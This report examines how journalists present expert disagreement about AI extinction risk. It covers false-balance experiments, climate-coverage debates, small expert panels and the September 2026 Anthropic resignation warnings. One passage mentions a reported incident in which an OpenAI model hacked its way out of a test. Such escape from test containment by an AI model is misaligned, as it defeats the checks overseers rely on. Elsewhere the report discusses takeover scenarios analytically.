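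This seems to contradict Koehler, whose participants had exact numbers and were still misled. The results probably differ because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who had both the numbers and the quotes with people who had only the numbers. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement could offset the damage that contrarian views had done. A statement can improve readers' estimates overall even if the quotes cancel part of the gain.

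In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) asked 714 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Before answering, four of the five groups read a mock news article that gave mainstream and contrarian scientists equal standing. Some of them first read a statement that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, a warning about how the tobacco industry had staged fake debates, or both.

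| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% |
| The 97 percent figure, then article | 86.1% |
| Figure and warning, then article | 83.9% |

The article lowered readers' estimates by about 5 points, and the figure raised them by more than 20. So for readers who start with a poor idea of what experts think, the figure can matter far more than the quotes. The group who read the figure still ended up 11 points below it, but we can't attribute the whole shortfall to the contrarians, because no group read the figure without the article.

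One experiment suggests that people underestimate the scientific consensus on climate change even when they aren't shown a contrarian. *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* (Rode, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot with 472 students. Those who read an article that included the 97 percent figure estimated the consensus at 87 percent on average, compared with 83 percent for those whose article left it out and 80 percent for those who read no article.

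In their main experiment, with 1,048 people, Rode and colleagues put two sentences about the scientific consensus just before the final paragraph of a news story about climate change raising the price of beer. This raised perceived agreement about as well as a bare statement of the consensus did, so a story doesn't have to be about the consensus to convey it. But neither version changed participants' other attitudes to climate change. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, too, the balanced article had no statistically clear effect on anything except perceived agreement. Readers may therefore learn what experts think without changing their own views much.

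### More guests or a warning

A broadcaster could invite more experts from the majority side instead of stating that most experts hold one view. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. The experiments had 101, 390 and 396 participants, mostly or entirely students in Germany. Participants read that health authorities recommended a vaccine against an invented disease, then watched a mock television discussion. The guests were either three supporters of vaccination and three deniers, or five supporters and one denier.

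Watching the discussion weakened people's attitudes to vaccination and their intention to get the vaccine, and giving supporters a five-to-one majority did not reliably reduce this effect. In the first two experiments only one guest on each side spoke, so viewers may have ignored the others, but the result was the same in the third experiment, when everyone spoke. Most viewers had noticed the imbalance. In the second experiment, 80 percent remembered exactly how many supporters had taken part.

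Warning participants beforehand worked better. Some read a short explanation of false balance before the discussion, without being told whether the discussion would be an example of it. In the second and third experiments, this reduced the damage to people's intention to get vaccinated and to their confidence in the vaccine, but it protected their general attitude to vaccination only in the second. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 2 to 4 percent of the variation that other factors in the experiment left unexplained.

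Han, Snook and Day (2026), in *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, had much less success with a warning, which had minimal effect. They told 307 people that nearly 90 percent of experts consider body language and other non-verbal cues an unreliable guide to lying. Some participants read nothing more, while others also read three comments from each side, or five from one side and one from the other, with or without a warning about fake debates. As in Koehler's experiments, balanced comments lowered perceived consensus despite the figure. They also reduced support for policies based on the experts' view.

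Schmid and colleagues measured people's own attitudes and intentions, while Han and colleagues asked people what experts think. A warning might stop viewers from being persuaded by a denier without correcting their beliefs about expert opinion. That can't be the full explanation, because the warning in Cook and colleagues' experiment raised estimates of expert agreement from 63.5 to 70 percent.

A better explanation may be that all of Han's participants already had the figure. In Cook's experiment, a warning brought no further benefit to people who had read that 97 percent of scientists agree (83.9 percent with the warning and 86.1 without). A warning gives readers a reason to distrust an even split but doesn't give them the real proportions, so it may be most useful when nobody has given them a number. Han's experiment was also small, with about 60 people in each of its five groups, and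 could easily have missed a benefit as modest as the one Schmid's team found.

### Do readers understand a range?

All these experiments describe expert opinion as a split between a few positions. A spread of probabilities is harder to take in, and researchers know much less about how readers interpret one. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026), a study of how to display several climate forecasts together, reports interviews with three specialists who regularly work with multiple models. Two of them thought misunderstandings were especially likely when the forecasts are reduced to a single summary. This supports showing the spread, but it is the opinion of two people, and it concerns forecasts from models rather than the views of experts.

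A range can also mislead readers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* cites research in which people's views on climate change or US gun laws influenced how they interpreted an ambiguous numerical range. The same could happen with "experts put the chance between 1 and 20 percent". That sentence doesn't show where most estimates fall, so a worried reader might picture most experts close to 20 percent and an unworried reader might picture them close to 1.

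The evidence on trust is mixed. According to a review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most participants in an early study of environmental health risks thought a government that discussed a range of estimates was being honest. In a similar follow-up, equal numbers agreed and disagreed that the government was being honest, and about a third thought the range made it seem less competent. A later analysis across several studies found that between 25 and 49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent saw them as a sign of the opposite.

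Those ranges expressed doubt about a quantity, and readers may react differently to a range that shows disagreement between experts. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* notes that people can attribute disagreement to the experts' bias or incompetence, or to the difficulty of the subject. Readers who blame the experts may trust them less, even if the experts disagree because nobody can know the answer.

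### Experiments about AI risk

None of the research described here compares two opposing quotes with a spread of expert estimates on AI risk. The closest studies measured how arguments changed people's own views, not what they thought experts believed.

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the danger of extinction. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 audience members before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Twenty-nine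 people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and the survey had no comparison group. Some people may also have felt social pressure to give higher answers after the talk. Since everyone attended the same event, the survey can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the talk.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans that found the opposite shift when people read both sides. Participants gave their p(doom), read one argument that AI is dangerous, and answered again. When the argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Without the counterarguments, increases outnumbered decreases. Presenting both sides therefore doesn't always have the same effect. The difference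 may be that Soares could answer the objections at Harvard, whereas in the poll they came after the argument and nobody replied to them.

The poll also tested an appeal to expert opinion, which told participants that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Of the eleven texts in the main round, this one did worst at raising people's estimates, behind even a control text about AI contributing to music production. One reader of the post suggested that the 5 percent figure had drawn people's estimates down toward it. The median starting estimate was 11 percent and the average was 24 percent, so 5 percent would have reassured many participants.

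With 500 people and eleven texts, each text had only about 45 readers, and AI Impacts itself calls the poll "small and scrappy". Still, the suggestion is worth taking seriously. A journalist who reports the median from a survey of AI researchers may expect it to alarm people, but readers who already expected something worse could become calmer without having misunderstood the number.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on several themes with 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilized them least, while jobs and children mobilized them most. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk don't distract people from AI's immediate harms, as Huber reported for the University of Zurich. Their finding counts against Lennard's argument that such stories do. Neither study shows what readers infer when experts disagree.

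### What carries over to AI risk

The clearest finding is that opposing quotes hide a strong consensus from readers. It doesn't apply to the probability of AI catastrophe, because experts have no such consensus on it. On the economic questions in Koehler's study that divided experts, the quotes hardly changed how much agreement readers perceived. The same may well be true of a story that pairs a high p(doom) with a low one.

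Some questions about AI risk have a clear majority answer. In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is lower than the agreement on Koehler's two high-consensus statements and far higher than the agreement on the other two. A story that quoted one researcher who agreed and one who didn't could plausibly make readers underestimate the majority, though probably by less than in Koehler's strongest cases.

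For p(doom), the more likely mistake is to misjudge how expert opinion is spread. If readers sort experts into two camps after reading two quotes, they may think half the field expects disaster and half dismisses it, with nobody in between. Their guess at a typical estimate could also shift toward the midpoint of the two numbers quoted. That midpoint was 45 percent in the earlier camp story, but it would be 5 percent if the reporter quoted estimates of 0 and 10 percent. So camp framing could make experts seem more or less worried than they are, depending on whom the reporter quotes.

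This is a reasonable guess, but Koehler's data give it little support. On the minimum wage, 27 percent of the economists were uncertain. A reader who forgot about them would see an almost even split among the rest, and should put the chance that two economists share a view at about 50 percent instead of 35. Forgetting the middle would therefore have raised some estimates of agreement, but Koehler's combined measure barely moved. The test was weak, because a table on the same screen showed the uncertain economists, and an ordinary story about doomers and skeptics has no such table. The quotes could also have made the economists seem more hostile to one another, which would have lowered the estimates of agreement.

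AI coverage also differs from these experiments in ways that could make the effect stronger. Koehler showed his economists as anonymous silhouettes with a sentence or two each, and he expects that a video of two experts arguing would distort perceptions more. None of the experiments gave the sides names like "doomer" and "accelerationist", so we don't know how such labels would change the effect. The effect could be weaker among readers who already have firm opinions about AI, because they may find it easy to dismiss an expert they disagree with. Koehler mostly avoided issues on which his participants would have strong views.

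A researcher could test the guess that two opposing quotes make readers overlook experts with views in the middle. The researcher could use the ten invented estimates from earlier, which range from 0 to 90 percent, and randomly divide readers into four groups. One group would read two opposing quotes, another the same quotes with camp labels, a third the full spread, and the last both the quotes and the spread. Each reader would then distribute 100 imaginary experts among several ranges of probability. If the guess is right, readers who saw only the quotes would put fewer experts between 1 and 20 percent than readers who saw the spread. All four groups would need the same ranges, because people in AI Impacts' poll gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, two of which covered answers below 5 percent.

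## Is pairing a doomer with a skeptic false balance?

That depends on what the two are arguing about. A story that gives equal standing to "AI will probably kill everyone" and "AI probably won't" misrepresents expert opinion, because fewer than one in five surveyed AI researchers think an outcome that bad is more likely than not. The charge of false balance is much harder to defend if the story pairs "the chance is worrying" with "the chance is negligible". People on both sides of the AI dispute make this charge, which they borrow from arguments about climate coverage.

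### What went wrong in climate coverage

The best-known evidence comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), which sampled 636 news stories about global warming from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with its cause, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of the warming. Another 35 percent included both views but stressed the human contribution, and so came closest to the scientists' own position.

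Boykoff and Boykoff drew that position mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body that reviews the research. Without a standard like this, they could have counted the balanced stories but not called them biased.

They also found that 78 percent of stories about how to respond to warming gave similar attention to cautious and urgent proposals. They called this bias too, because scientists had urged immediate, mandatory action. The blog Inkstain (2008) objected that the study confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection seems right. Scientists can measure warming, but how much to pay to limit it also depends on what people value, so reporters have good reason to air rival proposals.

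The geneticist Steve Jones examined the BBC's science coverage for its governing body, the BBC Trust. He thought it was generally excellent, but sometimes gave too much attention to marginal opinions about vaccines, genetically modified crops and climate change. The Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011) told program makers to avoid a "false balance" between well-established fact and opinion, but not to exclude critics. Jones thought the corporation was still making the same mistakes three years later, according to *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'* (Ponsford, 2014).

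Sharon Dunwoody, a journalism professor, was more sympathetic to reporters. In *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, published in Nieman Reports, she explained that they rarely have the time or training to judge which expert is right, so they include the competing views and trust that the truth is among them. Readers tend to conclude that nobody knows, so Dunwoody proposed weight-of-evidence reporting as a remedy.

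Her example is closer to AI risk than the usual ones about vaccines or the cause of global warming. It was a 2005 article in *Science* about whether melting ice could shut down the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. The article made clear that some scientists still considered a shutdown a major concern, but that most thought the currents would slow without collapsing. So a reporter covering a catastrophe that most experts think unlikely can still include the people who worry about it.

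### When is balance false?

Pairing opposing views is false balance only when the question is well defined, some people have relevant expertise, and the evidence or their opinion strongly favors one answer. Human-caused warming meets these conditions because it is a precise claim, climate scientists have studied it for decades, and nearly all of them accept it.

The charge of false balance is weaker if any of those features is missing. If the question is vague, both speakers may be right about different things. If nobody has relevant expertise, there is no expert majority to misrepresent. If experts split 60 to 40, one speaker from each side is a crude summary but not a very misleading one.

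Maxwell Boykoff has also complained of "faux balance", in which a program sets a real expert against someone who isn't one. The University of Colorado Boulder (2011) cites a 2009 CNN segment that introduced a founder of the Weather Channel as one of "two of the best experts on climate change". This complaint is about the speaker's qualifications, while false balance concerns how much support the speaker's view has. Even a highly qualified scientist can hold a view that almost no colleague shares.

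### The charge against *The AI Doc*

Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes both complaints in a review of *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that reached cinemas in March 2026. In the film, Daniel Roher, one of its two directors, is about to become a father and asks prominent people in AI what sort of world his child will live in.

Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that the film gives doomers standing they haven't earned. Her main example is its pairing of Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she calls "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". She also objects that the worst predictions come first, that Roher seldom challenges his guests, and that viewers don't learn what some of them have proposed elsewhere. Yudkowsky, for example, has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data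 center by airstrike.

Besides writing Harry Potter fiction, Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about this danger for more than twenty years. If Roher had replaced him with Geoffrey Hinton, nobody could have complained about qualifications, but viewers would still have heard that AI might wipe out humanity.

The review offers little evidence about how much support the doomers have. Weiss-Blatt defines false balance as equal treatment "even when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side", but she cites no survey or count of experts to show that this is true of AI risk.

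Her criticism of the film's structure is stronger. She says the film presents Tristan Harris, who gave the *AI Dilemma* talk, as the reasonable middle between doomers and accelerationists, and ends with his call to action. Harris's organization, the Center for Humane Technology, had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. A viewer who thinks Harris is neutral will misjudge where the middle of expert opinion lies. Replying to a reader, Weiss-Blatt agreed that the film includes the accelerationists' optimism, but said the ending is meant to recruit activists.

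Similar complaints followed in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Hubinger posted his estimate of more than 10 percent. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused reporters of building a news cycle on baseless comments from executives and the "vibes" of someone who had worked at Anthropic for four months. That understates Coxon's experience, since he had previously worked at OpenAI (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). But Bode is right that a job at an AI company isn't evidence for a claim about extinction.

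In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and blamed the interviewers for not asking follow-up questions. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had hacked its way out of a test. Ball thought the interviewer should then have asked whether he had any other evidence. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number, either. Booking a skeptic for the same program wouldn't have fixed this, because the skeptic's claims need follow-up questions too.

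### The same charge from the other side

People who take the danger seriously also accuse the press of repeating its climate mistakes. In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025, Hashim recalled that journalists spent decades on "both-sidesism" after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about climate change in 1988. Hashim feared they were doing it again by dismissing talk of human-level AI as a marketing stunt, even though the people building it were serious and independent scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio agreed that it could come soon.

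Applied to p(doom), the argument would be that giving a dismissive skeptic equal time makes a danger that many leading researchers accept look like a fringe worry. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (CNN, 2023). A reporter would therefore be wrong to present the concern as limited to a few eccentrics.

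Still, a list of signatures doesn't show how many researchers saw the statement and declined to sign, so it can't establish that the skeptics are a small minority.

The climate comparison is also looser than Hashim suggests. Boykoff and Boykoff found that in 1988 and 1989 most coverage stressed the human contribution to warming. Balanced stories took over in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of skeptics gained influence. But Hashim asks only that reporters take the possibility of human-level AI seriously and investigate it, and he accepts that the people predicting it could be wrong.

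Tegmark (2023) made a bolder comparison in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He argued that if half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, we would expect an emergency effort to deflect it. He said that half of AI researchers give AI such odds, and that the response has been denial and mockery. This is the figure that Harris and Raskin misused.

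Even if the figure were right, the other half of the researchers would give estimates below 10 percent, so the field would be divided. Tegmark himself complains that denial of superintelligence is common among AI experts, including some who work on safety. The asteroid comparison does show that a danger can deserve a great deal of coverage even without a consensus. That is a reason to run more stories about AI risk, but not to leave skeptics out of them.

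### Four claims, four verdicts

"AI could cause extinction" is too vague to test, since "could" covers anything from a one-in-a-billion chance to near certainty. If it means only that the chance is above zero, a debate between "possible" and "impossible" would give the "impossible" side far too much weight, because only seven of the AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament answered exactly zero. But few prominent skeptics say extinction from AI is impossible. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction, which leaves room for a tiny one.

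"Extinction is likely" is a minority view, at least if "likely" means a chance of 50 percent or more. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9 percent. No more than about 18 percent of participants can have answered 50 or higher, because that share answering 50 would produce a mean of 9 even if everyone else answered zero. The real share must be smaller, since many others gave answers above zero. Even among the safety leaders at the February 2026 summit, at least three-quarters answered 50 percent or less. A program that presents near-certain doom as one of two equal schools of thought creates a false balance, and Weiss-Blatt's complaint has some merit here.

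A deadline can also turn a common view into an unusual one. Many AI authors put the long-run risk at 10 percent or more, but Hubinger's forecast was about everyone dying within ten years. LEAP's median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill even a tenth of humanity by 2050. A reporter could fairly describe Hubinger's forecast as much more pessimistic than a typical panelist's, but it would be wrong to say the same of everyone who gives a figure of 10 percent.

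AI authors and superforecasters differ on whether the probability is negligible. If negligible means below 1 percent, most AI authors disagree, since 58 percent of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Most superforecasters in the tournament would agree, at least about extinction, as their median was 0.38 percent. Pairing someone who calls the probability negligible with a worried expert is false balance only if we have already decided to disregard superforecasters.

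The claim that the risk deserves research has wider support. In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed with a similar statement, so a one-on-one debate on this question comes closer to false balance.

The 2023 statement made the much stronger claim that the risk should be a global priority. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that researchers can reduce existential risk by working on pressing, tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority. Someone who accepts this can favor research on AI safety and still reject the statement. How to rank dangers is partly a question of values, like the climate policies that Inkstain wanted to keep separate from climate science. A two-sided debate is therefore often a reasonable way to cover it.

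All four claims differ from claims about climate change in the evidence behind them. Climate scientists agree because of measurements that anybody can inspect, while surveys about AI catastrophe mostly record judgments about something that has never happened. A story that pairs AI views with unequal expert support can misrepresent what experts think, but it is harder to say that it misrepresents the danger itself.

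### Who counts as an expert?

Whether a view looks marginal depends on whose views we count, and people in the AI dispute use at least four tests of expertise. The medians in this table describe somewhat different outcomes. The superforecasters' figure covers only near-total extinction, while the other two include disempowerment.

| Test of expertise | Group that passes | Median | Who looks marginal |
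|---|---|---|---|
| Published machine-learning research | Authors at AI conferences | 5% | People without such publications, such as Yudkowsky |
| Knowledge of AI safety | Attendees at the 2026 summit | 25% | Anyone below 5%, the lowest answer at the summit |
| Forecasting record | Superforecasters | 0.38% | Anyone near the summit's median |
| No financial interest | Unclear | Unknown | Staff of AI companies, and many of their critics |

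Machine-learning credentials are the easiest to check, and they rule out the Weather Channel problem. They don't settle the argument, because both the worried (Hinton and Bengio) and the skeptical (Ng and LeCun) have them. They also don't show skill at forecasting, and neither Hinton nor Demis Hassabis won his Nobel Prize for that. Ball notes that politicians cite Hinton's prize as a reason to believe his warnings, and is just as unimpressed by Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

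**Familiarity with the safety literature** seems more relevant, since someone who has never read the arguments for a danger is in a poor position to reject them. But people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to make a career of studying them than people who find them silly, who leave early. Counting only those who stayed would therefore produce a worried majority even if the arguments were bad.

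A forecasting record tests the skill we want, though over a few years instead of a century. Ball's article says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. But on the AI questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored, subject experts underestimated progress, so those errors are no reason to assume that they exaggerate what AI will be able to do.

The two sides' arguments look most alike when they discuss financial interest. Bode says that doom talk helps companies overstate what their software can do and prepares the way for laws that protect them from competitors. Tegmark says that most AI researchers get money from big technology companies, directly or through grants, and that a cynic could explain their denial that way, though he also blames ordinary cognitive biases. Weiss-Blatt, looking into financial interests, points to the Future of Life Institute,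 where Tegmark works.

All of these interests could be real, and they push people toward different views. Excluding everyone who has one would remove company staff, grant-funded safety researchers and a large share of academic computer scientists. It makes more sense to tell readers about the interest and then look at the argument. A resignation can change what someone stands to gain, so a reporter should ask whether a former employee like Coxon still owns shares in the company.

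"Experts reject the idea" and "experts are alarmed" can both be accurate, so a reporter who writes either has to state the criteria they used to decide who counts as an expert.

### What can a panel of five show?

Some outlets ask a handful of experts instead of a pair of spokespeople. In October 2025 The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, put the question to five researchers at Australian institutions. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports the result: "Three out of five said no."

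If three experts on a panel of five say no, that is almost no evidence about experts in general. Suppose only 40 percent of all experts would say no, and an editor picks five at random. The chance that exactly three of them say no is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6², or about 23 percent, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. Adding the chances of four noes (8 percent) and five (1 percent) gives about 32 percent, so nearly a third of such panels would have a majority for the minority view.

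Based on the panel's result, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of experts who would say no runs from about 15 to 95 percent. The headline would have reversed if one panelist had answered differently. A random sample of 100 would narrow the margin of error to about ten percentage points either way, but editors don't choose panelists at random. They look for people who are available, willing and able to write a clear answer, and sometimes for people who will disagree.

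Percentages can make a small panel look like a survey. ScienceAlert asked 11 experts whether AI is an existential threat and announced "an 82 percent consensus" that it is not. That figure represents nine people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 98 percent. MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* quotes one expert who dismissed "comic-book fantasies" and said that nearly all the "real AI experts I know" agreed. Counting only "real" experts makes it possible to exclude anyone who disagrees.

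The reasons given by The Conversation's panelists are more useful than the vote count. Seyedali Mirjalili voted yes, but was more concerned about people using AI to destroy civilization than about AI taking over by itself. Sarah Vivienne Bentley voted no because any threat "would appear to be human, not machine". They agree about where the danger comes from but voted differently, apparently because they disagree about whether to call it a danger from AI.

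Aaron Snoswell, who also voted no, likewise thought that any existential risks lie in human decisions. Simon Coghlan voted no because he saw little evidence that a superintelligent AI was coming soon, though he wouldn't rule out a breakthrough. Niusha Shafiabady voted yes, calling the 5 percent median from surveys small but "not negligible". Someone else could accept the same 5 percent and vote no, because the question included no threshold for how large a chance counts as a risk.

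If The Conversation had asked whether AI might take over without anyone intending it, Mirjalili might have said no, making the result four to one against. If it had asked whether people could use AI to cause an existential catastrophe, Bentley or Snoswell might have said yes, and the majority answer would have been yes. Asking a thousand experts the original question would have reduced the sampling error, but the question would still have been ambiguous.

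## When is a contested view of AI risk reported as settled?

A reporter can make a contested view look settled by quoting only people who hold it, or by dropping the words that mark it as an opinion. In September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, journalists and commentators on both sides of the debate did this within a few days.

### The September 2026 warnings

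On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him less than an hour and a half later. Hubinger made two claims that are easy to confuse. He spoke for his colleagues when he said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he attached no number to that belief. The figure he gave, more than 10 percent within the next decade, was his own estimate, which he introduced with "I personally think". He also described the risk from existing models as low, GDN Online reported.

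By Wednesday night Anderson Cooper was interviewing Coxon on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton had told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate. Staff at the big AI companies also commented online. Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers", while Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his own probability of literal extinction. By Thursday Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

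Critics suspected that the companies were hyping their products, but that is hard to believe in Coxon's case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. His sincerity has no bearing on whether he is right about extinction.

### How the coverage handled disagreement

Writers treated the same posts differently in four pieces from that week: the Axios news report on the extinction debate; Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer also on Axios; Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a list of nine experts; and Gary Marcus's reply to the CNN interview.

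| Piece | Whose views appear | Probabilities | Who disputes the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios on the extinction debate | Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton, Musk, Amodei, Christiano | 10 to 25 percent | Nobody |
| Scribner | Five people with estimates, plus a survey of 272 experts on smaller catastrophes | From 99.99 percent to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Yann LeCun |
| Zeteo | Nine AI researchers and executives | Over 10 percent from Hubinger, none from Wolfe | Nobody |
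| Marcus | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Marcus himself | Hubinger's | Marcus |

Axios told readers that the odds were "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", and all its examples came from people who are worried. It explained that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people were frightened, but it also makes Hubinger's estimate sound like an engineering result. Boeing's estimate would draw on test data and decades of flight records, which Hubinger doesn't have for superintelligence.

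Scribner did better. He included LeCun, wrote that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quoted Hinton calling such estimates "a wild guess". But a range from 99.99 percent to almost nothing doesn't show where most experts' estimates fall.

Scribner also printed a chart from the survey of 272 experts, in which "dangerous AI capabilities" had the highest chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, at 21.5 percent. The experts came from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). So readers learned whose estimates these were, but the experts were answering a different question from the one in the headline. A catastrophe in that survey could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Under the words "how AI could kill us all", a reader could easily take 21.5 percent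 for the chance of extinction by 2030.

Marcus was more careful than Zeteo about whom Coxon could speak for. He corrected false claims about Coxon's career and accepted Coxon as a source on what people at two companies think, adding that such thinking was "presumably not universal". His main argument was that nobody has explained with any sophistication how a motive plus superintelligence would lead to the death of every last human. That is a reason to think extinction unlikely, but in his title he told Anderson Cooper flatly that AI "is not going to" kill all humans by 2030.

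Marcus could have had most experts' support with a slightly weaker title. LEAP's median expert put the chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3 percent, or 1 percent if progress is rapid. His title also used Coxon's deadline rather than Hubinger's, so readers who took it as an answer to Hubinger's 10 percent would have been comparing a risk over about four years with one over ten.

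At least one outlet added the dissent later. Talking Points Memo followed up an earlier post on the subject with *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, which referred readers to Marcus and described him as a highly respected critic of AI.

### The risk reported as dismissed

The opposite error often starts with the London survey in which about 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) dropped the word "greatest", which makes researchers who ranked another worry higher seem not to worry about existential risk at all. The headline suits readers who dismiss the danger, but the article takes it seriously. It argues that most researchers haven't studied the question, and cites Field's finding that over three-quarters of experts think technical researchers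 should be concerned.

The survey's own team made a similar slip. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered the headline's question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam, who had read and sorted thousands of the replies, wrote further down that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Readers who stopped at the headline missed this, as well as Karanam's remark that the value of the answers did not lie in their predictive power.

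Another result from the survey can be misused in the same way. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. A researcher with a p(doom) of 5 percent could be in that majority if they expect AI to do enough good in the other 95 percent of cases.

Sometimes a headline is more dismissive than its article. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers called existential risk an "illusion" in the title of their 2023 Noema essay, but wrote in the text that extinction through a rogue superintelligence "is not an impossibility". They thought it extremely unlikely, mainly because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Before an AI could do without us, somebody would have to automate everything from mining to chip factories, and the researchers expected people to notice and intervene along the way. The essay makes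 a serious argument for a low probability, which the word "illusion" summarizes poorly.

The essay also contains a guess about the whole field. Its authors suspected that most AI researchers would not want to stop all AI research, and inferred that these researchers must see extinction as a distant prospect. Hubinger is a counterexample, since he puts the chance above 10 percent and stayed at Anthropic. People may keep working on a technology they fear because they think they can make it safer, or because it would go ahead without them. Opinion may have moved since 2023 as well. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. (Wanting to stop the most advanced work is still a long way from wanting to stop all of it.)

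In September the computer scientist Cal Newport replied to the Anthropic warnings by calling superintelligence a fairy tale. He stated as a fact that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create it, but then wrote of superintelligent machines that "we don't even know if they're possible", which means we can't rule them out. His narrower claim, that scaling up language models won't be enough, has real support. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Newport could have reported that majority and let readers judge how far it supports him.

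The science writer Philip Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story. Even if he were right about where the story came from, that wouldn't show it is false.

### How an opinion loses its owner

The simplest way to make a contested view look settled is to select people who hold it. Zeteo's list included only people who had issued a warning, so it is no surprise that all nine agree. If the leading companies employed 5,000 researchers and only 1% were alarmed, that would still be 50 people, enough for five such lists with no name repeated. Replies to a viral post are an especially poor sample, because people who agree have more reason to join in, and those who disagree may not want to argue with a colleague in public.

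Nature made a similar selection for the other side in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The editorial said such talk frustrated "many AI researchers and ethicists to whom Nature has spoken". Zeteo named the nine people it selected, but readers of the editorial couldn't tell how many people Nature had spoken to, or how many of them were not frustrated.

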